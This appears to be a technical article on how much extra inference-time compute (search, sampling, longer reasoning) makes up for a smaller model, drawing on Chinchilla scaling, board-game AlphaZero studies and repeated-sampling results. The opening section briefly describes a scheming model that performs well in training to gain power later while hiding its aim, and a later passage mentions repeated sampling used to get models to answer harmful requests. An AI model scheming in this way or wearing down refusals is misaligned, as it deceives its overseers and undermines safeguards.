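# The exchange rate between model parameters and inference-time compute

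## What is exchanged, and how a rate is defined

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts how it continues. Developers can improve one by giving it more parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. They can also let a trained model do more computation on each question. This computation is called inference-time compute, or test-time compute. Increasing it became a major way to improve performance in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers.

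A small model that works longer on a question sometimes scores as high as a large model that answers at once. The exchange rate between model size and inference-time compute is the factor by which inference-time compute must grow to make up for a given reduction in size. Safety researchers are interested in this rate because they need a common unit for the compute that hidden reasoning uses. An example is the reasoning of a scheming model, which performs well in training in order to gain power later and hides this aim.

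### Parameters, tokens and FLOPs

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To produce a token, the model performs a forward pass, in which it runs the latest token through its layers and uses stored results for the earlier text to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 forward passes.

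The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOPs per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this approximation and the matching one for training. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOPs per token, or 6ND for D tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 140 billion FLOPs for each token it generates. Training it on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, about as many as generating four billion answers of 1,000 tokens each.

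Both formulas are approximations, though they are closer than they look. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the training operations one by one for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The main omission is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it, because that work grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, in a network of standard shape, attention adds a fraction of about (text length) / (12 × width), where the width is the number of values that represent a token inside the network. At a width of 8,192, which is typical for 70 billion parameters, attention adds about 1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and doubles the computation for a text of 98,000. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) states more generally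 that 2N holds for large models, or for short texts and small vocabularies. It is least reliable for small models with very long chains of thought, a case that matters for this exchange rate.

### The Chinchilla law

Size is only part of what training puts into a model. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models on 5 to 500 billion tokens and fitted a formula to their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The formula carries the name of the model they built with its help, Chinchilla:

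L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model's loss can go below E. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even after perfect training. The term B/D^β is the further loss from stopping training after D tokens. Both terms shrink as powers of their resource, so each doubling of N reduces A/N^α by the same fraction, but by a smaller absolute amount each time.

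The original fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published figure and found that these constants fit it poorly, partly because they were rounded and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these give a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The shortfalls from size (0.081) and from data (0.075) are almost equal.

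The law also determines the best model size for a given training budget. With 6ND held constant, more parameters mean fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest where 1% more of either would reduce it equally, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows as training compute to the power β/(α+β). This exponent is 0.51 with the corrected constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods put it between 0.46 and 0.50. So the best model size grows roughly as the square root of training compute. With 100 times the compute, the best model has about ten times the parameters and is trained on about ten times the tokens.

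Kaplan and colleagues had earlier arrived at an exponent of 0.73, which favours much larger networks trained on comparatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the difference directly by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind the original fit were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under each interpretation of the counts and still got about 20 tokens per parameter.

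### Ways to spend compute on an answer

A trained model can use more compute in six main ways. Tree search, used in chess and Go programs, explores many possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best ones. Repeated sampling draws many complete answers to the same question and keeps one. Verifier-guided search chooses which attempts to develop further using a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer or a step in it is correct. Longer chains of thought let the model write more intermediate reasoning before it answers. Layer reuse passes a token through the same block of parameters several times. Parallel streams send several variants of the input through one network side by side and merge the results.

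All of these mechanisms can be measured in FLOPs by counting forward passes, but their returns per FLOP can differ. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, argues that no single scaling exponent covers inference-time compute, because the gain depends on the task, the verifier and how good the model already is. Extra compute helps little if the model is very weak, because it mostly repeats its failures, or very strong, because it has little left to gain. The gain therefore has to be measured separately for each mechanism.

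### The equal-performance curve

Take an invented test with a target score of 60%. Suppose that models of four sizes can all reach it, provided that each writes enough tokens:

| Parameters | Tokens per answer | Inference-time compute (FLOPs) | Compute relative to the row above | σ between the rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 250 | 8 × 10¹² | | |
| 8 billion | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2 times | 1 |
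| 4 billion | 8,000 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 4 times | 0.5 |
| 2 billion | 128,000 | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8 times | 0.33 |

The four rows are points on an equal-performance curve, which contains every combination of model size N and inference-time compute C that reaches the same score. The exchange rate for going from 8 to 4 billion parameters is 4, because the number of tokens grows eightfold but each token takes half as much compute in the smaller model. For this reason, a rate in tokens is always higher than the rate in FLOPs.

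The substitution elasticity σ expresses the same trade as the percentage of parameters whose loss hurts performance as much as losing 1% of inference-time compute. At σ = 0.5, losing 1% of compute hurts performance as much as losing 0.5% of parameters. Between two points on the curve, σ is the logarithm of the size ratio divided by the logarithm of the compute ratio, so the middle step in the table gives log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. Over a stretch where σ stays constant, a model r times smaller needs r^(1/σ) times the compute, so size is harder to replace when σ is low.

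When C is plotted against N on logarithmic axes, the slope of the curve is −1/σ. The exchange rate is another form of this slope. If the curve were a straight line, one number would describe the whole trade. In the table, the slope goes from −1 to −2 to −3, so each halving of N multiplies C by a larger factor than the one before.

There is good reason to expect such bending. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the Chinchilla law to repeated sampling by adding a term G/k^γ, where k is the number of samples and sampling uses 2Nk FLOPs. Write s = αA/N^α for the sensitivity of the loss to size and g = γG/k^γ for its sensitivity to the number of samples. A model with 1% fewer parameters can draw 1% more samples for the same compute, so the net harm of shrinking it is proportional to s − g, and the elasticity is σ = g/(s − g). As k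 rises, g and σ both fall towards zero, so extra samples replace fewer and fewer parameters. When k is small, g can exceed s, in which case the smaller model is better at equal compute.

Measured curves bend in the same way. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared the scores of many released models and found that the curves were roughly L-shaped because performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, the usable span is often a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A rate measured inside that span may not hold outside it.

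### Parameters, training compute and lifetime compute

Studies trade different quantities against inference-time compute, and a rate for one quantity does not apply to another. Some studies vary only the number of parameters and keep the training data fixed. Others compare models by training compute, in which size and data change together. A company planning a product cares about total lifetime compute, meaning the training run plus every answer the model will ever give.

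According to the corrected Chinchilla constants, a 35-billion-parameter model can match the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model if it is trained on 2.6 times as many tokens. This raises training compute by 30% and halves inference-time compute per token. Comparing the two models by size alone would wrongly suggest that the larger model's extra parameters contribute nothing, because it ignores the additional data that replaced them in the smaller model.

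Roberts and colleagues observed something similar in real but very small models. They gave every model the same training and inference-time compute. Their best small model, with 37 million parameters, solved 57.9% of simple arithmetic reasoning questions, against 18.4% for one with 901 million. By the 6ND formula, the small model had seen about 24 times as much text. It could also draw about 24 samples with the compute the larger model needed for one, and a question counted as solved if any sample was right. The result is good evidence for training small models longer when they will be sampled many times, but it does not isolate the effect of parameter count.

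The most often quoted rates are against training compute. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times more inference-time compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. Ruiloba Portilla gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models with the full amount reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though the post gives 1.4.

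Suppose, for illustration, that both groups had followed the Chinchilla optimum. The models with less training compute would then be 3.2 times smaller and use 3.2 times fewer FLOPs per token, so 14 times as many tokens would take only 4.5 times as many FLOPs. This 4.5-fold increase in inference-time compute would offset a tenfold cut in training compute, which is the same as a 3.2-fold cut in both parameters and data. Offsetting a cut of one order of magnitude would therefore take 0.66 orders of magnitude more inference-time compute if the cut is in training compute, and 1.3 if it is in parameters, with data cut equally. Neither figure is very reliable as a measurement, because each group averages the best models in a wide band, and these models differ in much besides training compute. Even so, mistaking the cut in training compute for a cut in parameters would make the exponent wrong by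 a factor of two.

Lifetime compute also depends on how much people use the model, which is separate from the model's abilities. The 35-billion-parameter model above takes an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOPs to train but saves 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs on every token, provided that its answers are no longer than the larger model's. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Popular models easily exceed this kind of threshold, which helps to explain why developers now train well beyond the Chinchilla ratio. Google's Gemma 2, at 9 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens, or almost 900 per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by a factor of about 0.58 each year relative to the Chinchilla optimum for their training compute.

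"Parameters" can mean either total or active parameters. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, the active ones, to process each token, and the N in 2N then counts only these. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 5.6 times as many total parameters as gpt-oss-20b, released the same day, but only 1.4 times as many active ones, and it took 9 times as much training compute. If the smaller model caught up by reasoning longer, the exchange rate would depend on which of these three ratios was used.

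## Tree search in board games

Board games make the exchange rate comparatively easy to measure. Every game has a clear result, the networks can be small enough for one researcher to train hundreds of them, and a single setting controls how long the program searches before each move. In Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute replaces about a fifteenfold increase in search.

### How the program picks a move

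*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at the best move. The value predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

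AlphaZero checks these guesses with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations in many short rounds called simulations. In each simulation, the program does the following:

1. It starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
2. It runs the network on that position to get a policy and a value.
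3. It passes the value back up the path and updates the average value of every move on it. The sign flips at each turn, because a good result for one player is a bad one for the other.

On the way down, the program always takes the move a with the highest score:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √n / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the move's policy probability. The search has visited the position n times and tried the move n(a) times. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them more.

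*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a typical case, in which the network initially gives the highest probability to a move that wins a pawn. Suppose the policy gives this move a probability of 0.6 and a safer move 0.2. After 16 visits, 12 of them to the pawn move, the search has found a dangerous reply. The pawn move's average value has dropped to 0.1, while the safer move's is 0.3. With c = 1.5, the pawn move scores 0.38 and the safer move 0.54, so the next simulation explores the safer move.

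After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. A long search depends mostly on the value output, because the policy affects only the exploration term. Neumann and Gros (2024) note in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that replacing the value output with random numbers would make the program play almost at random. Giving every move the same policy probability would weaken its play only somewhat.

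Each simulation takes about one forward pass, so the inference-time compute for a move is roughly the number of simulations times the compute per pass. Training also uses search. The program plays games against itself, searching before every move, and the network learns to predict the visit counts from those searches and the final results of the games. The network's predictions before any search therefore come to resemble the results of earlier searches.

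### Elo ratings

Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and 400 points gives 91%. The expected score depends only on the difference between ratings, so each study can choose its own zero point.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain what Elo's logarithmic scale means for scaling. If each player has a strength such that their expected score is their share of the two players' combined strength, their rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength. Strength is therefore proportional to compute if every tenfold increase in compute adds 400 points, but only to the square root of compute if it adds 200.

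### The Hex measurement

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules work on a board of any size, and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set perfect play at zero Elo, so weaker players have negative ratings.

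The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks as they trained. Each pair of opponents played 1,024 games, for a total of about 700 million. During these games, as in training, every snapshot used a search tree of 64 nodes, each representing one board position.

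For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any snapshot achieved. On every board, this rating is flat at first, then climbs steadily and finally levels off at perfect play. During the climb, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 500 Elo. This slope is about the same for all board sizes, although each step up in size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones also rated every snapshot against a single top player, in case the mix of opponents had distorted the ratings. The results were noisier, with a slope of 600 Elo per tenfold increase.

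Jones measured the trade between training and search in a further experiment on the 9×9 board, varying the search trees of finished snapshots from 1 to 512 nodes. Each snapshot's Elo follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, against the logarithm of tree size. Extra nodes help most in the middle of the range and little at either end. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula to the curve for a network with two layers of 128 neurons. The formula accurately predicted the ratings at larger tree sizes, which they had left out of the fit.

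Jones then found the combinations of training and inference-time compute that reach the same Elo. On logarithmic axes, they form roughly straight lines. Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the inference-time compute needed for a given Elo by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of a single-node search.

These lines are equal-performance curves with training compute in place of parameters. Their elasticity is ln 10 / ln 15, or about 0.85, so ten times more search has the same effect as about seven times more training compute (10^0.85). This is within Forethought's range of 3 to 10 for language models. Even if the lines stayed straight from 1 to 512 nodes, going from one end of that range to the other would have the same effect as only about 200 times more training compute.

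The figure of 0.85 is a rate for training compute, not for parameters alone. Jones varied training compute by changing the network's width, its depth and the length of the training run, so a program with a tenth of the training compute will usually have both a smaller network and a shorter training run. Separating the two effects requires knowing how the best network size changes with the training budget.

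### Why the two kinds of compute trade so closely

Jones had expected inference-time compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

Training uses far more compute than searching for a single move. The largest 9×9 training runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A network with two layers of 512 neurons, which is big enough for perfect play on this board, takes about 500,000 FLOPs per forward pass, so a 32-node search takes 1.6 × 10⁷. At Jones's rate, cutting training to 10¹⁶ FLOPs would save 9 × 10¹⁶ and add about 2.2 × 10⁸ to every move. The program could play about 400 million moves before the extra search used up the saving.

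But that explanation doesn't account for the exponent. Search could use billions of times less compute than training whether offsetting a tenfold cut in training took twice as much search or a thousand times as much. AlphaZero's training method more likely explains why a cut in training can be offset by a nearly proportional increase in search. Most of its training compute goes into self-play, which is itself search. Neumann and Gros (2022) count about 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass. If training mainly stores the results of past searches, it is less surprising that training and search have similar returns.

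Training also does not improve a network's predictions equally in all positions. Neumann and Gros (2024) found that Connect Four networks predict results best in the positions that occur most often. These are mostly early positions, which are the hardest to solve by search because so many continuations follow from them. A conventional solver needs far less time for the rarer, later positions. The network is therefore most useful in the opening, and search can most easily make up for its weaknesses near the end of the game. The 10-to-15 rate is an average over whole games, so the rate in any one position could be quite different.

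Jones also noticed that a player with twice the compute of its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won. Jones wondered whether players in effect draw from a pool of strategies in this way, and whether other games would show the same pattern. Connect Four and Pentago do not, since their slopes imply that doubling training compute gives an expected score of only 59%.

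### The best network size for a training budget

In 2022, Neumann and Gros trained agents to play Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five marbles and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. The agents' networks had hidden layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide, and the agents used 300 simulations per move. Neumann and Gros repeated every training run six times to see how much chance affected the results. They rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

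With enough training, strength grew as parameter count to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so ten times more parameters added about 350 Elo. When compute was limited and each agent had the best size for its budget, strength grew as training compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo per tenfold increase. The corresponding exponent for Jones's Hex data is about 1.3. Neumann and Gros do not know why it is so much higher, but suggest that the game or the network shape could be responsible. Tuning may also have contributed, since Jones adapted AlphaZero heavily to small boards, while Neumann and Gros deliberately kept mostly standard settings.

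These two exponents determine how the best network size grows with training compute, written here as C. If strength is proportional to N^0.88 and, at the best size, to C^0.55, then the best N is proportional to C^(0.55/0.88). The resulting exponent is 0.62 for Connect Four and 0.63 for Pentago, which closely matches the sizes of the best agents. With ten times the training compute, the best network is about 4.2 times larger, and the other factor of 2.4 goes into self-play. Language models under the Chinchilla law have an exponent of about 0.5. Multiplying Jones's elasticity by the Connect Four or Pentago exponent gives a rate for parameters, but only a rough one, because it combines results from different games.

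According to the same trend, the original AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were up to 100 times too small for their training compute. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this extrapolation because Go and chess are much larger games and those programs used a different type of network. They also point out that a smaller network can be preferable because it takes less compute per simulation, which allows more search within a time limit.

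The trend failed in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, where the exponent was 0.49 and the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. Neumann and Gros later found the same problem in Checkers. In Oware, the large networks had become better at predicting nearly empty boards late in the game, where moves are easy to find anyway, and worse at openings. An exchange rate is meaningless here because the smaller network is already stronger and needs no extra search to match the larger one.

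An appendix to the 2022 study directly compares network size with search by giving fully trained Connect Four agents the same inference-time compute per move. A network that used a tenth of the compute per forward pass could therefore run ten times as many simulations. Larger networks were still stronger up to a certain size, which increased with the compute budget. This agrees with the formula from Roberts and colleagues, in which a smaller model can perform better than a larger one at equal compute when the number of samples is low.

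At the largest budgets, strength again grew as a power of network size, with an exponent β significantly below 0.88. If strength is the product of a power of size and a power of the number of simulations, the elasticity with respect to parameters is σ = (0.88 − β)/β. This equals 1 when β is 0.44 and rises as β falls. The formula is only a guide, because the 0.88 comes from agents with exactly 300 simulations and may change with deeper search.

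### Small networks with deep searches

Chess provides a more direct measurement. Braun trained a network of 6.32 million parameters through self-play for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. He also trained a much smaller network, with about 470,000 parameters, on positions and search results saved from self-play. Both networks then played against the chess engine Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on its search:

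| Searches per move | Elo, 6.32 million parameters | Elo, 0.47 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

Search adds almost 1,600 Elo to the larger network, half of it in the first 100 simulations. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds 469, close to the 425 Elo per tenfold increase that Jones's figures imply for Hex. The next two steps add only 189 and 137. Part of this decline comes from running several simulations at once in the deepest searches, so each one uses slightly less information. Braun measured this loss at 19 to 45 Elo for 1,000 simulations, which is too small to explain the decline on its own. Plain tree search also levels off in Connect Four, where *AlphaViT* (2024) reports large gains up to 1,600 simulations, none at 3,200 and about 30 Elo at 6,400.

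By these ratings, the small network with 10,000 searches is as strong as the larger one with 330 to 560. The range reflects the choice of Stockfish opponent, which changes the larger network's ratings by about 100 Elo at these depths. The small network therefore needs 18 to 31 times as many searches, but each search takes about 13.4 times less compute, so the exchange rate in FLOPs is only 1.3 to 2.3.

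Braun also matched an earlier small network, 13.2 times smaller than its teacher, directly against that teacher. It drew level when it had 850 searches to the teacher's 64, which is almost exactly equal compute. The three comparisons give the following rates for a roughly 13-fold cut in parameters:

| Searches, small network | Searches, large network, at equal strength | Exchange rate (FLOPs) | σ |
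|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 64 | 1 | unlimited |
| 10,000 | 330 to 560 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 3 to 9 |
| 100,000 | 770 to 1,600 | 4.7 to 9.6 | 1.1 to 1.7 |

At shallow search depths, a network with 13 times fewer parameters needs no extra compute to match the larger one, but the extra compute it needs rises quickly when the search is already deep. Equal-performance curves are expected to bend this way. The exact numbers are uncertain because each rating is based on 100 games and has a margin of about 50 Elo either way. They also apply only to small networks that learn from data produced by larger ones. A small network that had to generate its own training games might do worse.

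The rates include only the network's arithmetic, but a program also spends time managing the tree and moving data. In the time the teacher took for 64 searches, Braun's earlier small network could run 186, rather than the 850 predicted from arithmetic alone, and it trailed the teacher by 166 Elo.

When a small and a large network search equally deeply, deeper search does not reliably close the gap between them. In another of Braun's experiments, a network with 1.33 million parameters trailed its teacher by 176 Elo when both had 25 searches, and by 258 when both had 250. A better network directs its search better, so it gains more from each additional simulation. Two studies of chess programs with other kinds of search had different results. In *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025), the gap between a small and a base model stayed at 30 to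 50 Elo from depth 2 to depth 6. One more level of depth gave the small model between 61 and 215 Elo, more than enough to catch up with a base model searching one level less deeply. In *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), the smaller model caught up at depths 4 and 5 with one planning method but stayed 100 to 250 Elo behind at every depth with another.

How much search helps also depends on the quality of the network's evaluations. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) added 100 simulations of tree search to two chess networks that normally play without any. One gained 111 Elo and the other only 2, compared with about 800 for Braun's network. A network that had learned to predict how the game would continue, playing without tree search, was 542 Elo stronger than the first network was with search.

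*Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) used a small and a large network in the same search tree for the game NoGo, so that the small one could examine many positions with little compute while the large one judged fewer positions more accurately. Training with this mixed search produced a large network that was 226 to 252 Elo stronger than the best one from ordinary training on the same budget, even when it played without the small one.

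## Sampling many answers and keeping a correct one

Repeated sampling uses more compute by drawing k answers to the same question, and it succeeds if at least one of them is correct. The answers usually differ because a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. The probability of success is pass@k, and researchers call its average over a set of test problems coverage. If a program can reliably pick out the correct answer, a small model often reaches the same coverage as a large one with less compute. If the program makes mistakes, even unlimited samples may not be enough.

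### One problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each try. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with p = 0.02 matches a single try from a model with p = 0.30 once 0.98^k falls to 0.70. This gives k = ln 0.70 / ln 0.98 = 17.7, so the weaker model needs 18 samples. If the stronger model is ten times larger and both write answers of the same length, the 18 samples take 1.8 times as much compute as the stronger model's single answer. The exchange rate for this tenfold cut in parameters is therefore 1.8, and the elasticity σ is log 10 / log 1.8, or about 3.9.

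If the stronger model also draws several samples, the weaker model has to draw 17.7 for each of them, however high the target. The exchange rate between two models is therefore constant on a single problem. It varies with the target only when a benchmark mixes problems of different difficulty.

### The first large measurements

Much of the research on repeated sampling starts from the measurements in *Large Language Monkeys*, for which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F), competitive programming (CodeContests) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite). A proof checker or a set of software tests verified the answers to the last three. For GSM8K and MATH, they compared each final answer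 with the known solution, which a user would not have.

Coverage rose on all five tasks. Pythia 160M, a research model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where each sample is a complete multi-step attempt at a repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

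Brown and colleagues also compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 at equal compute. They counted the compute for processing the question only once, because all samples share it. The smaller model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F at every budget, so the exchange rate was below 1. On CodeContests, the larger model was almost always better.

The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries, perhaps because they had trained on little code. Repeated sampling helps only when a model has some chance of solving a problem in one try, so there is no exchange rate to measure where that chance, p, is practically zero.

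### Why coverage follows a power law

In most of these experiments, coverage followed a power law in the number of samples:

−ln(coverage) ≈ a / k^b

The fit was poorer for some models, particularly on MiniF2F. The law is surprising because the failure rate on any one problem, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the difference comes from averaging over problems with very unequal values of p.

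*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example of how much this inequality matters. On average, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solves MATH problems on 27% of its tries. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries per problem would give 96% coverage. The actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). After k tries, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p far above 1/k and almost certainly not those with p far below it. The share of unsolved problems is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k. If the values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate would be exactly 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 tries and 1% after 100. More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 has the form w · p^(b−1), the average failure rate for large k is

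∫ e^(−kp) · w · p^(b−1) dp = w · Γ(b) / k^b

The gamma function Γ(b) is a constant here. When failures are rare, −ln(coverage) nearly equals the failure rate, which gives the observed law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in k requires this shape near zero. If b is below 1, problems become denser towards p = 0, so the benchmark contains many that the model hardly ever solves. At b = 0.3, taking ten times as many samples only halves −ln(coverage).

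On a benchmark without such problems, the failure rate doesn't follow a power law. In one experiment that made repeated attempts to get models to answer harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered every request within the sampling budget, and the attempts' failure rate fell faster than any power law.

### Rates for one family of models

The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of size. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the power law to seven of them on 128 MATH problems. The exponent b rises with size, from 0.194 at 70 million parameters to 0.370 at 12 billion. Solving the law for k gives the number of samples that each model needs for a given coverage:

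k = (a / −ln(coverage))^(1/b)

The exchange rates below follow from these fits, assuming answers of equal length:

| Coverage | Samples, 12 billion | Samples, 1 billion | Samples, 160 million | Rate for a 12-fold cut (FLOPs) | Rate for a 75-fold cut (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 15 | 43 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 28 | 121 | 433 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 123 | 698 | 3,110 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
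| 70% | 741 | 5,750 | over 10,000 | 0.65 | |

All the rates are below 1, so the smaller models reach each score with less compute. Their advantage shrinks as the target rises, because a smaller b means each further gain takes a larger multiple of samples. If both fits held beyond the data, the 1-billion model would lose its advantage at about 87% coverage, where it would need over 100,000 samples. The 70-million model loses its advantage between 10% and 20% coverage, as its rate against the 12-billion model rises from 0.76 to 1.8.

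These rates are approximate. For Pythia 160M, the fitted law gives 61% coverage at 10,000 samples, compared with the measured 57%. It underestimates the number of samples needed to reach 57% by a factor of about 1.5.

Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of k and noticed that the curves for models of the same family looked like sideways-shifted copies of one another. If the copies were exact, the exchange rate would be the same at every score. The exponents differ, so the copies are only approximate.

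*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that may explain why the curves are similar and why they differ: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z))), where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a hard question, p is close to e^(d(θ − z)), so lowering the ability by δ multiplies the samples needed by e^(dδ). If d were the same for all questions, this multiple would be the same for all the hard ones, and the curves would be parallel. If d varies, so does the multiple. The evidence for applying the formula to repeated sampling is still preliminary, as it comes from 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 samples each.

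### The Train-to-Test law

Roberts and colleagues let model size, training data and the number of samples vary together. Their Train-to-Test law predicts L, which here is the average of −ln(pass@k) over the questions in a test:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

With an inference-time budget of C FLOPs per token of the answer, a model with N parameters can draw k = C/(2N) samples. The last term then becomes G · (2N/C)^γ, which grows with N because a larger model can draw fewer samples. The term A/N^α shrinks as N grows. The best model size balances these two effects against the amount of text the training budget allows.

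They fitted the law to 106 saved models with 5 to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They tested the models on four existing benchmarks and four sets of simple questions written by other language models. In the main comparison, every model had the same budgets of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs per answer token.

One of the benchmarks, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. A model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9% of its questions, while the best model trained near the Chinchilla ratio, with 455 million, solved 27.3%. The small model could draw 27 samples and the larger one only two. The small models also won on the other tests:

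| Test | Best small model | Best model near the Chinchilla ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Everyday cause and effect | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
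| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The small models still scored higher than the larger ones after further training on questions from the three science benchmarks. Their smallest relative lead was on SciQ, where a model with 84 million parameters scored 66.8% and one with 347 million scored 57.6%.

These comparisons do not give an exchange rate for parameters, because the small models had also trained on much more text, 12 times as much in the case of LAMBADA. The formula does give one if D stays fixed. With s = αA/N^α and g = γG/k^γ as the sensitivities of L to size and to the number of samples, the elasticity is, as derived earlier,

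σ = g / (s − g)

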